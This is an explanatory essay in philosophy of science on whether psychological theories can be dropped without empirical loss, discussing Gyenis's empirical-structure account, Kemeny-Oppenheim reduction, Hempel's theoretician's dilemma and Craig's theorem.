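# Can theories of the mind be dropped without losing empirical content?

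## What would it mean to drop a theory of the mind without empirical loss?

A mental theory is any theory that describes people in terms of mental states such as beliefs, desires, emotions and pains. Scientific psychology contains many such theories, and ordinary people use an informal one whenever they explain someone's actions by what that person wanted or thought. Physics describes the same people as arrangements of particles and fields, without mentioning mental states. Philosophers of mind and of science ask whether physics could still describe every observable difference between people and situations that a mental theory describes. If it can, mental theories add nothing to the observable content of science, and in that sense people could drop them without empirical loss. This would leave open whether people would lose something else, and whether beliefs and pains would turn out to be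 unreal.

Suppose a woman touches a hot pan, winces, pulls back her hand and says "that hurts". In everyday terms, the heat causes her pain, she wants the pain to stop, and she believes that moving her hand will stop it. The same events can also be described in physical terms. Heat from the metal excites nerve endings in her skin. Signals travel along nerve fibres to the spinal cord and brain, other signals return, and muscles in her arm and face contract. Her chest pushes air past her vocal cords, producing sound waves.

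The everyday description seems to add nothing that anyone could observe. The physical description already includes the wince as a contraction of facial muscles and the words as sound. If a doctor asks the woman to rate her pain from zero to ten, her answer is another sound, or a mark on a form. Suppose a second woman touches a similar pan and says "that's fine". A psychologist would record a difference between the two women, and so would a physicist with good enough instruments, because their words move the air differently. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, uses this point about sound waves to argue that present-day physics can detect every difference that present-day psychology can.

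The physical description has to be broad. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles the kind that does. It adds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone, and that speech is only one of several behaviours that express it. A person may also report pain when an observer can find no damaged tissue, which Cohen, Weisman and Quintner treat as a paradox in the definition itself in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*. So a physicist who examined only the burnt skin and the nerves leading from it might well miss the difference between someone in pain and someone who is not. The claim about physics therefore covers the brain, the face, the voice and, if necessary, the person's surroundings. It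 concerns only observable differences. Pain is something people feel, and philosophers disagree about whether the feeling could differ while everything physical stayed the same.

### The terms of the debate

A special science is any empirical theory other than physics. The standard examples each deal with a restricted class of things, such as organisms in biology and minds in psychology. Gyenis also counts everyday theories that have observable consequences. The most important of these here is folk psychology, the practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, pains and other mental states. Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, borrows an example from a novel, in which the character Bill Bob tears the pages out of a pocket Bible because he believes it is a chequebook and wants to buy candy. A reader who follows this explanation relies on a rule of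 thumb stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*: people who want something, and believe that acting a certain way is the best way to get it, will tend to act that way.

The empirical content of a theory is what it implies about observable things, not its vocabulary or the unobserved things it posits. Ptolemaic astronomers explained the paths of the planets by epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones. Their theory's prediction of where Mars will appear on a given night is part of its empirical content, but the epicycles are not. A theory is empirically dispensable when another theory can represent every observable difference between situations that the first can represent.

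This relation between theories is modelled on a relation between properties called supervenience. Mental properties supervene on physical properties if no two things can differ mentally without also differing physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy and the original must then have the same shape, weight and pattern of colour, so those properties supervene on the molecules of the canvas. They can still differ in price, which depends on who painted them. Supervenience often holds in one direction only. For example, a washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but not mentally, since neither has a mind. Supervenience is also only a pattern of covariation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that one can state that the pattern holds without knowing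 why.

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or depends wholly on the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) introduces it with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical, but nobody has to add the symmetry once the dots are in place. Physicalists think minds, cells and law courts are related to the physical world in roughly this way. Non-reductive physicalists agree that mental properties depend on physical ones but deny that they are identical with them. Their usual reason is multiple realization, which means that things that differ physically can share a mental property. For example, two people might feel the same pain while their brains differ electrochemically. Eliminativists hold that some or all mental states, as commonly understood, do not exist. An eliminativist about belief expects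 the word "belief" to be abandoned like "demon", a word that people once used to explain strange behaviour but that refers to nothing.

The question of dispensability grew out of an attempt to unify the sciences. In the 1930s the logical empiricists Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath hoped to do this by translating all scientific statements into one shared language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* traces how later writers changed the aim. Ernest Nagel wanted to derive the laws of one science from those of another. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim asked in 1956 when one theory explains all the observations that another explains, and called theoretical terms "in a sense a luxury". In the 1960s W.V.O. Quine, Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty considered whether talk of the brain might replace talk of sensations and beliefs, and James Cornman named eliminative materialism in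 1968. The version that Gyenis published in 2025 compares theories only by which situations they can distinguish, and requires neither translation nor a judgment about what exists.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who hears that physics makes psychology dispensable may take this to mean any of several things. Applied to pain, they are:

- Physics registers every observable difference that theories of pain register, so those theories are empirically dispensable.
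- The word "pain" has a definition in physical terms.
- The laws about pain follow from the laws of physics.
- Pain causes nothing.
- Pain does not exist.

A theory can be dispensable even though the things it describes are real and have effects, as the temperature of a gas shows. Suppose two sealed boxes of gas each have a thermometer and a pressure gauge. Thermodynamics describes each box by its pressure, temperature and volume, while statistical mechanics describes it by the motions of its molecules. If the thermometers give different readings, the molecules in the two boxes must be moving differently. Statistical mechanics therefore captures every difference that thermodynamics does, which makes thermodynamics empirically dispensable. Statistical mechanics also captures further differences, since two boxes with identical readings will still contain molecules on different paths.

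Yet hardly anyone concludes from this that temperature is a fiction. As Gyenis remarks, physicists still count temperature and pressure among the notions of current physics. If someone heats one of the boxes until it bursts, an engineer will say the rise in temperature caused it. Perhaps the molecules alone burst the box, but that is a claim about causation and needs its own argument. Statistical mechanics can capture every difference in temperature without settling whether temperature has effects.

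Electrical and thermal conductivity give a sharper reason to think that something can be real even if a theory of it is dispensable. By the Wiedemann–Franz law, the ratio between a metal's thermal and electrical conductivity depends only on its temperature. Suppose the law holds exactly. Then a description of the temperature and thermal conductivity of every piece of metal would capture every difference in electrical conductivity, and a description of temperature and electrical conductivity would capture every difference in thermal conductivity. Each description would make the other dispensable. If dispensable properties did not exist, metals would have neither conductivity, which is absurd.

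Whether the posits of a superseded theory survive depends on what the new theory contains. Physicists replaced their older theory of light but kept light, which they identified with a form of electromagnetic radiation. Modern accounts of schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome replaced demonology, and nothing in them resembled a malevolent spirit closely enough for people to keep believing in demons. In both cases people could do without the old theory. An eliminativist who argues from the premise that psychology is dispensable must therefore still give a reason to think that pain is more like demons than like light. A theory can also be indispensable even if its posits don't exist. Epicycles were never real, but astronomers could not drop Ptolemy's theory without losing predictions until they had a better theory of the planets.

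A definition requires much more than tracking differences. J.J.C. Smart argued in 1959 that sensations are brain processes, but in the same article he denied that "ache" means the same as any phrase about the brain. Similarly, people could tell hot soup from cold long before anyone connected heat with molecular motion, and that connection was a discovery about heat, not about the meaning of a word. Definitions do imply tracking, however. If every mental term had a physical definition, physicists could restate whatever psychologists say, and psychology would immediately be dispensable.

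The laws of physics do not contain the word "pain", so to derive psychological laws from them, on Nagel's account, one has to add "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. Suppose neuroscientists found that one brain state reliably causes another, that being in the first state is being in pain, and that being in the second is wanting relief. They could then derive the folk-psychological law that pain causes a desire for relief. The claim that mental differences track physical ones does not supply such bridge laws. It implies only that a person in pain differs physically in some way from an otherwise similar person who is not. That physical difference could vary from one case of pain to another, and it will if multiple realization is common. Even within physics, the old laws can seldom be derived exactly. Kenneth Schaffner pointed out in 1967 that Maxwell's electromagnetic theory yields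 only a corrected version of the earlier optics, because one of Fresnel's laws about the intensity of light was slightly wrong.

### In principle and in practice

A claim of empirical dispensability is about what can be distinguished using each of two theories, given good enough measurements, and leaves open whether anyone could make those measurements or do the calculations. Thermodynamics, for example, is dispensable in principle, but we still need it for nearly every practical purpose. A litre of air in an ordinary room contains more than 10^22 molecules, and no one will ever record their paths, so heating engineers use thermometers.

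The gap is at least as wide for the woman and the pan. A friend who hears only "that hurts" can predict that she will keep her hand off the pan for the rest of the evening. A physicist making the same prediction from physics alone would have to know the state of her brain and of much of the kitchen, and then calculate how they would change.

Kemeny and Oppenheim built some of this practical concern into their definition of reduction. The replacing theory must explain every observation that the old theory explains and be at least as well systematized, which means roughly that its explanatory reach must make up for its complexity. Gyenis requires neither explanation nor economy. A physical theory might match each psychological difference with some physical difference, but in such a disorderly way that no scientist could survey it. Psychology would then be empirically dispensable by Gyenis's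 standard but not reduced by Kemeny and Oppenheim's. Dispensability is therefore easier to defend than reduction, but less follows from it.

Eliminativists have often discussed only what is possible in principle. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, holds that Quine never meant his remarks on replacing psychological explanations as advice to psychologists, let alone to laypeople. Rorty allowed that one could in principle deny that tables exist, though for practical reasons nobody does. On Tümkaya's reading, the early eliminativists first asked when scientists should revise or retire a mental term, and drew any conclusions about what exists only afterwards.

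Scientists can also stop using a term while accepting that it applies to some things. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, because it groups unrelated plants that happen to be unwelcome, but gardens still contain weeds.

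## How can the empirical content of two theories be compared?

*On reduction* (Kemeny and Oppenheim, 1956) compares theories by the observations that each can explain. On its definition, a theory of the brain that lacks terms such as "belief" could still reduce a psychological theory, provided that it explains all the same observations and is at least as well systematized. Only observations known at the time count, so new data could undo a reduction that once held. While the reduction holds, scientists can give up the psychological theory. Jacquette (2014), in *Algebra of Theoretical Term Reductions in the Sciences*, quotes Kemeny and Oppenheim's instruction to drop the reduced theory "from our body of theories" and strike out any of its terms that the reducing theory lacks. Jacquette adds that they hesitated to eliminate such terms altogether.

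Without the condition on systematization, a neuroscientist could claim to have reduced psychology merely by adding to a theory of the brain a list of every observation that psychologists have explained. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the condition excludes such ad hoc reductions because it requires a theory's complexity to be offset by what the theory explains and predicts. But Kemeny and Oppenheim never defined systematization clearly. Wagner (2024), in *On the concept of systematization in the Kemeny-Oppenheim approach to intertheoretical reduction*, tries to recover its meaning from work that Oppenheim published in the 1920s and 1930s. Kemeny and Oppenheim also left open how to count a theory's terms, and Jacquette argues that two theories can therefore meet their conditions without any genuine reduction.

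The definition also assumes that scientists can separate observational terms from theoretical ones, and that both theories use the same observational terms. Many later philosophers rejected the separation because they thought that what people report observing depends partly on the theories they hold. The second assumption is also problematic for theories of the mind. A clinician may record that a patient complained of severe pain, while a physicist would record a series of changes in air pressure. Before applying the definition, someone would have to decide whether these records describe the same observation.

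### Six levels, from particles to social groups

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Oppenheim and Putnam asked whether such reductions could eventually unify all the sciences. By Kemeny and Oppenheim's earlier definition, one branch of science reduces another if some theory in the first reduces the accepted theories of the second. Oppenheim and Putnam were mainly interested in "micro-reduction", where the reducing branch deals with the parts of the things the other branch deals with. Cell biology, for example, deals with the parts of animals. They sorted the objects of science into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Psychology belongs to the fifth level, since its objects are whole people and animals.

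Micro-reduction is transitive: if one branch micro-reduces a second, and the second micro-reduces a third, then the first micro-reduces the third. Oppenheim and Putnam relied on this to answer the complaint that nobody could explain human behaviour by atomic physics. They agreed that it would be "fantastic" to explain even the simplest psychological regularity directly by subatomic theories. But scientists might explain psychological laws by the behaviour of neurons, that behaviour by biochemistry, and biochemistry by atomic physics. Psychology would then reduce to atomic physics in principle, although deriving one person's behaviour from elementary particles would remain hopelessly impractical.

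Oppenheim and Putnam thought it "utopian" to expect all the major theories at one level, or a whole branch of science, to reduce to a lower level without passing through the one in between. They were judging which theories scientists could realistically construct, and the successes they cited mostly link neighbouring levels. Watson and Crick's model of DNA used the structure of a molecule to explain how cells copy genetic information. Hoagland gave a cellular explanation of the Weber–Fechner law, which relates the strength of a sensation to the strength of the stimulus. But physicists already explained many properties of molecules directly by the laws of elementary particles. There was also little evidence at the higher levels, where Oppenheim and Putnam described the available cellular explanations of memory, motivation and emotional disturbance as "more or less hypothetical". They offered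 the unity of science only as a working hypothesis.

Oppenheim and Putnam also noticed that reduction becomes trivial if a theorist may invent terms freely. If "Tran" means the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, one can "explain" why water is transparent by the hypothesis that all its atoms are Tran. The same method would reduce psychology, using a property that an atom has whenever it belongs to someone in pain. They therefore tied each level to the theoretical terms that scientists normally use for it at present. For elementary particles, these include position in space and time, mass-energy and electric charge.

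Within those limits, they did not require definitions. If one branch explains everything that another explains, scientists can use the first in place of the second even when they cannot define the second's terms. Gyenis's account also allows replacement without definition, but it does not require explanation, so one can compare physics with psychology directly instead of going level by level.

### From theories to space-time regions

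Gyenis starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories that are correct about observable things, whatever else they imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports that this view has few adherents but remains highly influential. In van Fraassen's 1980 definition, a theory specifies a family of models, roughly the ways things could be if the theory were true, and identifies which parts of each model represent observable phenomena. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable parts of at least one model have exactly the same structure as the phenomena that experimenters report.

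No current theory of physics would pass this test if it had to cover every observable phenomenon exactly and throughout the universe. None covers every phenomenon, none fits even one chosen type exactly, and those that fit very closely do so only for certain places and periods. Gyenis therefore asks whether a description fits selected aspects of a limited space-time region closely enough. A space-time region is a place over a period of time, such as a kitchen for ten minutes.

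Gyenis calls the things that fit or fail to fit "history-descriptions". A history-description is any account of how events may unfold in some part of the world for some time. In Newtonian physics, it is a solution of the equations of motion. In folk psychology, it might be "she was in pain for a minute and then forgot about it". The term is neutral on whether theories consist of sentences, models or equations.

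A history-description h is empirically adequate to a region R, according to a theory T, if it meets three conditions:

- T allows h to represent the selected observable aspects of R and to leave out others.
- h can represent those aspects throughout R and only there.
- What h implies about observable quantities matches the measurement reports from R, within the margin that T allows.

A history-description can be adequate even if it is wrong about everything unobservable. For example, Newtonian physicists could describe ten years of planetary motion by representing the Sun and the Earth as two points and ignoring the rest. They could also use ten points, for the Sun and nine planets, or ten solid spheres, or 10^55 tiny elastic balls arranged in ten round clouds. Gyenis counts all four descriptions as adequate to the same ten years, given suitable starting positions and velocities, although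 real planets do not consist of elastic balls.

The empirical content of a region according to a theory is the set of all the theory's history-descriptions that are adequate to it:

e(R,T) = {h : h is a history-description of T, and h is empirically adequate to R according to T}

The empirical content of the whole theory is the rule that assigns such a set to every region. For some regions the set is empty. Newtonian predictions for the orbit of Mercury are off by 43 arcseconds per century, which adds up to about 119 degrees, a third of a full circle, over a million years. No Newtonian description of the planets is therefore adequate to a period that long, however detailed it is. Newtonian physics also fails in very small regions, because of quantum effects. Gyenis compares it with two other theories:

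| Theory | Very small region | Planets for ten years | Planets for a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian physics | no adequate description | adequate descriptions | no adequate description |
| General relativity | no adequate description | adequate descriptions | adequate descriptions |
| Quantum mechanics | adequate descriptions | adequate descriptions | no adequate description |

At the other extreme, all of a theory's history-descriptions might be adequate to the same region. The theory would then be unfalsifiable there, since nothing that happened in the region could conflict with it. The fewer of a theory's descriptions are adequate to a region, the riskier its claim about that region. Economists use "empirical content" similarly, to mean the data that would refute a theory.

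### Comparing how theories sort regions

Gyenis compares theories by asking which regions each one groups together, because two theories rarely share any history-descriptions. In thermodynamics, for example, a history-description of a box of gas gives its pressure, temperature and volume at two times, with the restriction that pressure times volume divided by temperature stays the same. It would be pointless to ask whether this equals a description of moving particles.

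If boxes of gas in two rooms are in equilibrium and give identical readings for five minutes, the same thermodynamic descriptions fit both rooms. The rooms therefore have the same content under thermodynamics, but different contents under statistical mechanics. Every theory partitions all regions into groups, so that each region belongs to exactly one group and two regions share a group if and only if they have the same content under that theory. Gyenis calls this partition the theory's empirical structure.

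Theories with entirely different vocabularies can be compared because a group contains only regions. The clinician and the physicist no longer have to agree on whether they recorded the same observation. Each only needs to be able to tell whether two consulting rooms differ.

Now let T and U be any two theories. Gyenis gives three equivalent conditions:

1. Whenever two regions have different contents according to T, they have different contents according to U. In symbols, for all regions R1 and R2, if e(R1,T) ≠ e(R2,T), then e(R1,U) ≠ e(R2,U).
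2. There is no pair of regions whose contents differ according to T but are the same according to U.
3. Every group in U's empirical structure lies wholly inside some group in T's.

By definition, T supervenes on U if the first condition holds, U makes T empirically dispensable if the second holds, and U refines the empirical structure of T if the third holds. The first two conditions are the same claim in different words. They imply the third because U assigns the same content to all the regions in any one of its groups, so by the second condition T does too, and those regions all fall within one of T's groups. Conversely, if each of U's groups lies inside one of T's, two regions to which T assigns different contents cannot share a group in U.

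Gyenis applies the definition to Newtonian gravitational theory and its successor, general relativity. If Newtonian theory assigned different contents to two ten-year periods in the solar system and general relativity assigned them the same content, Newtonian theory would have an empirical success that general relativity lacks. Physicists widely believe that general relativity has all of Newtonian theory's successes, and if so, Newtonian theory supervenes on it. General relativity does not supervene on Newtonian theory, because it can assign different contents to two periods of a million years each for which Newtonian theory has no adequate description.

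In that last case Newtonian theory assigns both periods the same content, namely none. Similarly, if physics had no adequate description of any room with a person in it, it would assign all such rooms the same content and could not separate any two of them. Physics must therefore describe people adequately, at least in the respects that would separate the rooms, before psychology can be dispensable.

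Gyenis uses "physics at a certain time" to mean all the theories that physicists generally accept at that time. Together, these theories make psychology dispensable if, for every pair of regions that psychology separates, at least one of them separates the pair. No single theory has to separate every pair. Counting only accepted theories also rules out the trick with invented properties, because no accepted theory of physics contains a property that atoms have only when they belong to someone in pain.

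Often U will also separate regions that T does not. Gyenis then says that T strongly supervenes on U, and that U makes T "non-fundamental" as well as dispensable. For example, two rooms might differ only in that one contains an extra molecule of ammonium. Molecular physics separates these rooms, but psychology and the other special sciences probably do not. The paper describes both ordinary and strong supervenience as reflexive, meaning that every theory has the relation to itself. This is true of ordinary supervenience but not of strong supervenience. For psychology to supervene strongly on itself, it would have to separate two regions that it does not separate. Strong supervenience is transitive but never reflexive, like the relation "taller than". The mistake does not affect Gyenis's argument, which depends on transitivity.

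### An example with four rooms

Imagine that psychologists and physicists are interested in only four rooms, R1 to R4, each with one person in it for ten minutes. The people in R1 and R2 report pain, the people in R3 and R4 do not, and psychology describes no other difference between the rooms. Psychology's empirical structure is {R1,R2}, {R3,R4}.

Suppose physics sorts the rooms as {R1}, {R2}, {R3,R4}. Each of these groups lies inside one of psychology's groups, so physics makes psychology dispensable. Physics also separates R1 from R2, perhaps because one person is taller, so psychology supervenes strongly on physics.

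Now suppose that physics sorts the rooms as {R1}, {R2,R3}, {R4}. The middle group contains one person who reports pain and one who does not. Psychology distinguishes these two rooms and physics doesn't, so psychology is not dispensable. Physics isn't dispensable either, since it separates R1 from R2 and R3 from R4, which psychology groups together.

Both versions of physics divide the rooms into three groups and separate five of the six possible pairs, whereas psychology separates only four. But in the second version, psychology separates the one pair that physics does not. So psychology can be indispensable even when another theory separates more pairs.

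### Registering a difference without predicting it

A region includes everything that happens in it, including outcomes. Suppose a psychologist holds separate ten-minute sessions with two women and asks each at minute eight whether she is in pain. One says yes and the other says no. Physics assigns the two sessions different contents because the answers are different sounds, but a physicist might still have been unable to work out at minute seven what either woman would say. Under this definition, then, physics could make psychology dispensable without predicting anything that people do.

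The first seven minutes of each session are also regions, so if psychology separates them, physics must too. But any physical difference is enough to meet the definition, even if a physicist couldn't infer the answers at minute eight from the difference at minute seven.

An "archive theory" could have complete sound and video recordings as its history-descriptions, with no laws to connect one moment with the next. Any two sessions that a psychologist could tell apart by watching and listening would have different recordings. If the archive counts as a theory, it makes this part of psychology dispensable, yet nobody could use it to predict what the next patient will say. It resembles the list of observations that a neuroscientist might append to a theory of the brain. The condition on systematization would exclude the archive, but Gyenis's definition has no such condition.

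Unlike the archive, physics has laws that physicists use to make predictions. But the comparison of empirical structures does not use those laws directly. Gyenis acknowledges that one could state a more informative relation by adding how the formal structures of the special sciences relate to those of physics. Someone who wanted to replace psychology for prediction would need to add something of that kind.

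### What if no two rooms are physically alike?

A more serious problem is that psychology may supervene on physics only trivially. The universe probably contains no two rooms with people in them that are physically exactly alike, unless it is so vast that whole rooms repeat. If all these rooms can be distinguished physically, the empirical structure of physics puts each one in a group of its own. A group with one member lies inside whatever group psychology puts that room in, so psychology would supervene on physics. But so would any other way of sorting the rooms, including a random one.

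Another inference from Gyenis's definition is the odd result that a theory unrelated to anyone's mind can make psychology dispensable. One such theory would describe only the exact moments at which radioactive atoms in the walls of a room decay. Brick contains enough of these atoms that two ten-minute sessions in brick rooms will almost certainly never produce the same list of moments. The decay theory therefore puts every session in a group of its own, which by the definition makes psychology dispensable for all sessions in brick rooms. Yet nobody could learn from the decays whether a patient was in pain.

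A theory that tolerates error can still distinguish two situations when some descriptions fit both. Suppose a theory tolerates errors of up to half a degree, and thermometers in two rooms show 20.1 and 20.2 degrees. A description that gives the temperature as 20 degrees fits both rooms, but one that gives it as 19.65 degrees fits only the first. Tolerance enlarges the set of descriptions that fit each room, but the two sets differ, so the theory still distinguishes the rooms. It would fail to do so only if the readings themselves were coarser, for instance if both thermometers showed whole degrees.

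The difficulty arises because Gyenis compares only regions of the actual world, whereas philosophers usually intend supervenience to cover possible cases as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix* to its entry on supervenience defines a weak form, on which no two things in the same possible world can differ in one set of properties without differing in another. Even this form applies to every possible world, although it compares things only within each world. Theory supervenience applies only to the actual world, where exact physical duplicates may be too rare to test it.

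The objection shows that the definition is easy to satisfy, and that satisfying it therefore reveals little about the relation between minds and bodies, but it does not show that psychology is indispensable. The definition covers only what did happen. Gyenis's argument that every difference registered in psychology is also registered in physics supports a claim about what would have happened as well, because it relies on how psychologists measure things. If a patient had answered differently, the answer would have been a different sound. No such connection exists between the answer and the decays in the wall.

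### Adding possible rooms

Gyenis remarks that one could widen the account to possible regions, but warns that doing so with the standard notion of physical possibility "risks circularity". On that notion, a situation is possible if it is consistent with the laws of a given theory. Circularity might arise, for example, because nobody has taken measurements in a merely possible room. If a theory's own laws supplied the missing readings, the theory would automatically be adequate to all of its possible rooms.

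Gyenis's suggested alternative comes from Norton's *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022). For Norton, a situation is empirically possible only if the evidence we actually have gives it some positive support. Consistency with the evidence is not enough, because the evidence may be irrelevant to the situation. Support comes in degrees. For example, what astronomers know about how stars form gives some support to the idea that two stars in a neighbourhood of the galaxy have almost the same mass, and more support if the neighbourhood is larger. One can also set a minimum degree of support. If the minimum is a probability of 0.001, tossing a fair coin ten times without getting a head is not empirically possible, because its probability is 1 in 1,024.

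Something can be physically possible without being empirically possible. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (Gyenis, 2025) gives the example of a completely empty world, which is consistent with the laws of most physical theories. It is not empirically possible, because any evidence for it would consist of facts about the actual world, and those facts imply that the world isn't empty. Quantum mechanics even allows someone who is peacefully asleep to be levitating above the bed two seconds later, although the probability is so small that this would never happen in the history of the universe.

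Gyenis leaves the details of the wider account for later work. To meet the triviality objection, the account would have to allow two rooms with the same list of decays and different answers from the patient, because the decay theory fails only if such a pair is possible. But any particular list is extremely improbable. If the account set a minimum probability such as 0.001, a second room with exactly the same list would not count as possible, and the decay theory would pass again.

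It would be better to hold the list fixed and ask what else could have happened in the room. The evidence strongly suggests that the patient could have said "yes" instead of "no" given the same decays, since nothing indicates that decays in a wall affect what people say. Norton also has notions of hypothetical and counterfactual possibility, and Gyenis combines them with empirical possibility into a single notion of "conditional inductive possibility", which looks suited to such questions. One could then test physics in the same way, by holding fixed everything it describes in the room, including the movement of the air, and asking whether the evidence supports any remaining difference that a psychologist could detect. If the evidence supports none, physics passes this test and the decay theory does not.

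The wider account would also need a criterion for when a description is adequate to a room that nobody has measured. The natural criterion is that the description matches the readings instruments would have given. Gyenis already relies on such counterfactual facts when comparing two actual rooms, because the rooms have the same psychological content only if the people in them would have given identical answers to any question, including questions nobody asked.

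Norton's notion would favor one side in some disputes about the mind. Some philosophers argue that two people could be physically identical yet differ in conscious experience, because the description of such a pair contains no contradiction. Norton would reply that this shows only that the pair is logically possible, and that empirical possibility requires positive evidence.

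## Can logic alone remove mental terms from a theory?

Gyenis's definition compares psychology with physics, but earlier philosophers of science had found ways to remove the mental terms from a psychological theory by logic alone while keeping all its observable consequences. If these methods work, mental terms are dispensable whatever physicists discover.

A toy theory about drinking shows how the methods operate. It has three laws:

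1. Anyone who has gone a day without drinking wants a drink.
2. Anyone who has just seen water run from the tap believes that there is water in the tap.
3. Anyone who wants a drink and believes that there is water in the tap goes to the tap.

Real people break all three laws, but suppose the laws have no exceptions. "Wants a drink" and "believes there is water in the tap" are the theoretical terms. An observer can check directly whether someone has gone without drinking, has seen the water run or goes to the tap. Together the laws imply that anyone who has gone a day without drinking and has just seen water run from the tap goes to the tap. This direct law contains no mental terms, yet it yields every prediction about observable behaviour that the three laws yield. A psychologist who cared only about those predictions could keep the direct law and drop the other three.

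### The theoretician's dilemma

The behaviourist B.F. Skinner recommended that psychologists leave inner states out of their explanations. According to Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), Skinner pictured a psychological explanation as a causal chain with three links: an observable event, an inner state that psychologists usually cannot observe or control, and a piece of behaviour. If the first link determines the second and the second determines the third, then the first determines the third, and psychologists may as well study that connection directly.

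Hempel turned this into a dilemma about every science. If a theory's terms and principles serve their purpose, they establish definite connections among observable things, so a law that states those connections directly can replace them. If they do not serve their purpose, nobody needs them. Either way, they are unnecessary. Hempel observed that this conclusion suits extreme behaviourists, but he did not accept it, and he spent most of the essay on whether the direct laws are always available and good enough.

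A theoretical term is easy to remove when it has a definition. The generalization "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Hempel defines specific gravity as weight divided by volume, so one can put that quotient into the law and drop the term without losing anything.

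Mental terms are hard to remove by defining them in terms of behaviour. Edward Tolman and two colleagues proposed in 1946 that a rat expects food at a certain place if this sentence is true of it: if the rat is hungry, has learned one path, and now finds that path blocked with others to choose from, it will run down the one that points to the place. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so by this definition a rat that has never been near the maze expects food there. Rudolf Carnap avoided the problem by specifying what such a term means only for animals under the test conditions, and leaving open whether it applies to others. But then no phrase about behaviour can replace the term everywhere. Economists have tried something similar with the theory of revealed preference, which replaces "prefers" with patterns of choice.

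### Craig's theorem

The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that one can remove terms from a theory without defining them. If we divide a theory's vocabulary into words to keep and words to remove, Craig's theorem implies that there is a second theory that contains only the words to keep and has exactly the same consequences in those words as the original.

The theorem applies only if there are mechanical procedures, ones that always finish, for deciding whether an expression is a term of the theory, which side of the division it falls on, whether a sentence is an axiom, and whether a series of sentences is a valid proof. Hempel thought that scientists could formalize almost any theory to meet these conditions. The one important exception he knew of was a theory without definite rules for applying its terms to observable things. The statistician Abraham Wald thought that rules for doing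 this are always somewhat vague.

Folk psychology looks like an exception of this kind, because no rule fixes which behaviour shows that someone wants a drink. Hempel suggested that definite statements of probability could capture this vagueness, and Craig's theorem would then apply. But someone would first have to write those statements down, so the theorem applies to a formalised version of folk psychology rather than the one people actually use.

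The proof is surprisingly short. Matos (2014), in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?*, sets it out in a version by Hilary Putnam, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Have a machine produce all the proofs in the theory, in order of length, and write down what each one proves.
2. Cross out every conclusion that contains a word to be removed. This leaves an endless list of sentences S1, S2, S3 and so on.
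3. Replace the second sentence by "S2 and S2", the third by "S3 and S3 and S3", and in general the nth by n copies of itself joined by "and".
4. Use these repetitive sentences as the axioms of the new theory.

The repetition makes it possible to recognize the axioms without changing what they say, since "S3 and S3 and S3" is true exactly when S3 is. Without it, there may be no way to tell how long to wait for a given sentence to appear on the list from step 2, because a sentence the machine has not produced yet may still come later. With it, one can always tell from the number of copies. For a sentence with forty copies, one runs the machine until it has produced forty entries and checks whether the fortieth is the sentence being repeated.

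The new theory supports the same deductive predictions as the old one. Suppose the old theory, together with an observation O1, implies an observation O2. Then the old theory alone implies "if O1, then O2". That sentence contains only observational words, so the new theory implies it too. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, points out that the same procedure could remove mental states from psychology, or mathematics from physics.

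Scientists would gain little from doing so. Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, even where a few would do. The direct law is enough for the drinking theory, but the method would add endless restatements of it, such as "anyone who does not go to the tap has either had a drink within the last day or not just seen water run from it". Craig admitted that the axioms do not simplify anything or give "genuine insight", and the philosopher Hartry Field called the procedure "bizarre trickery". The method also depends on the theory it is meant to replace, because the machine in step 1 needs the original axioms with their mental terms. Kemeny and Oppenheim's demand for systematization would presumably rule out such a replacement, as it rules out a bare list of observations.

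Bas van Fraassen objected that sorting a theory's words cannot identify its observable part. The sentence "There is something inside her that nobody can see, and it sends her to the tap" contains no technical or mental terms but is about something unobserved. A theory could lose the word "belief" and still contain such sentences. Conversely, Putnam noted that people apply the observational word "red" to blood cells too small to see. Gyenis's account avoids this difficulty because it compares which situations a theory can separate, whatever words the theory uses.

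### Do theoretical terms help with induction?

Hempel himself argued that the dilemma rests on a mistaken view of what theories are for. Craig's method preserves deductive connections, in which the observations and the theory together guarantee the prediction. But scientists also make inductive inferences, in which the evidence only makes a conclusion probable, and Hempel argued that they may need theoretical terms for these.

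The example is a deliberately simple theory of white phosphorus. According to the theory, all white phosphorus has five observable properties: it smells of garlic, causes skin burns, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. No observable property in the theory guarantees that something is white phosphorus.

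Suppose a chemist finds a lump with all five properties. The chemist infers that it is probably white phosphorus, and so predicts that it will burst into flame in warm enough air. Craig's method cannot reproduce this inference. The theory's only observational consequences are truths of logic, since everything in it would still hold if there were no white phosphorus and nothing had that ignition temperature. Craig's replacement would therefore have no empirical content.

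Theories of pain may well have the same form. A clinician may know many signs of pain but none that guarantees it. The clinician may still infer from several signs that a patient is in pain and will accept a painkiller. If every law in the clinician's theory runs from pain to its signs and effects, Craig's method would leave nothing to support that prediction.

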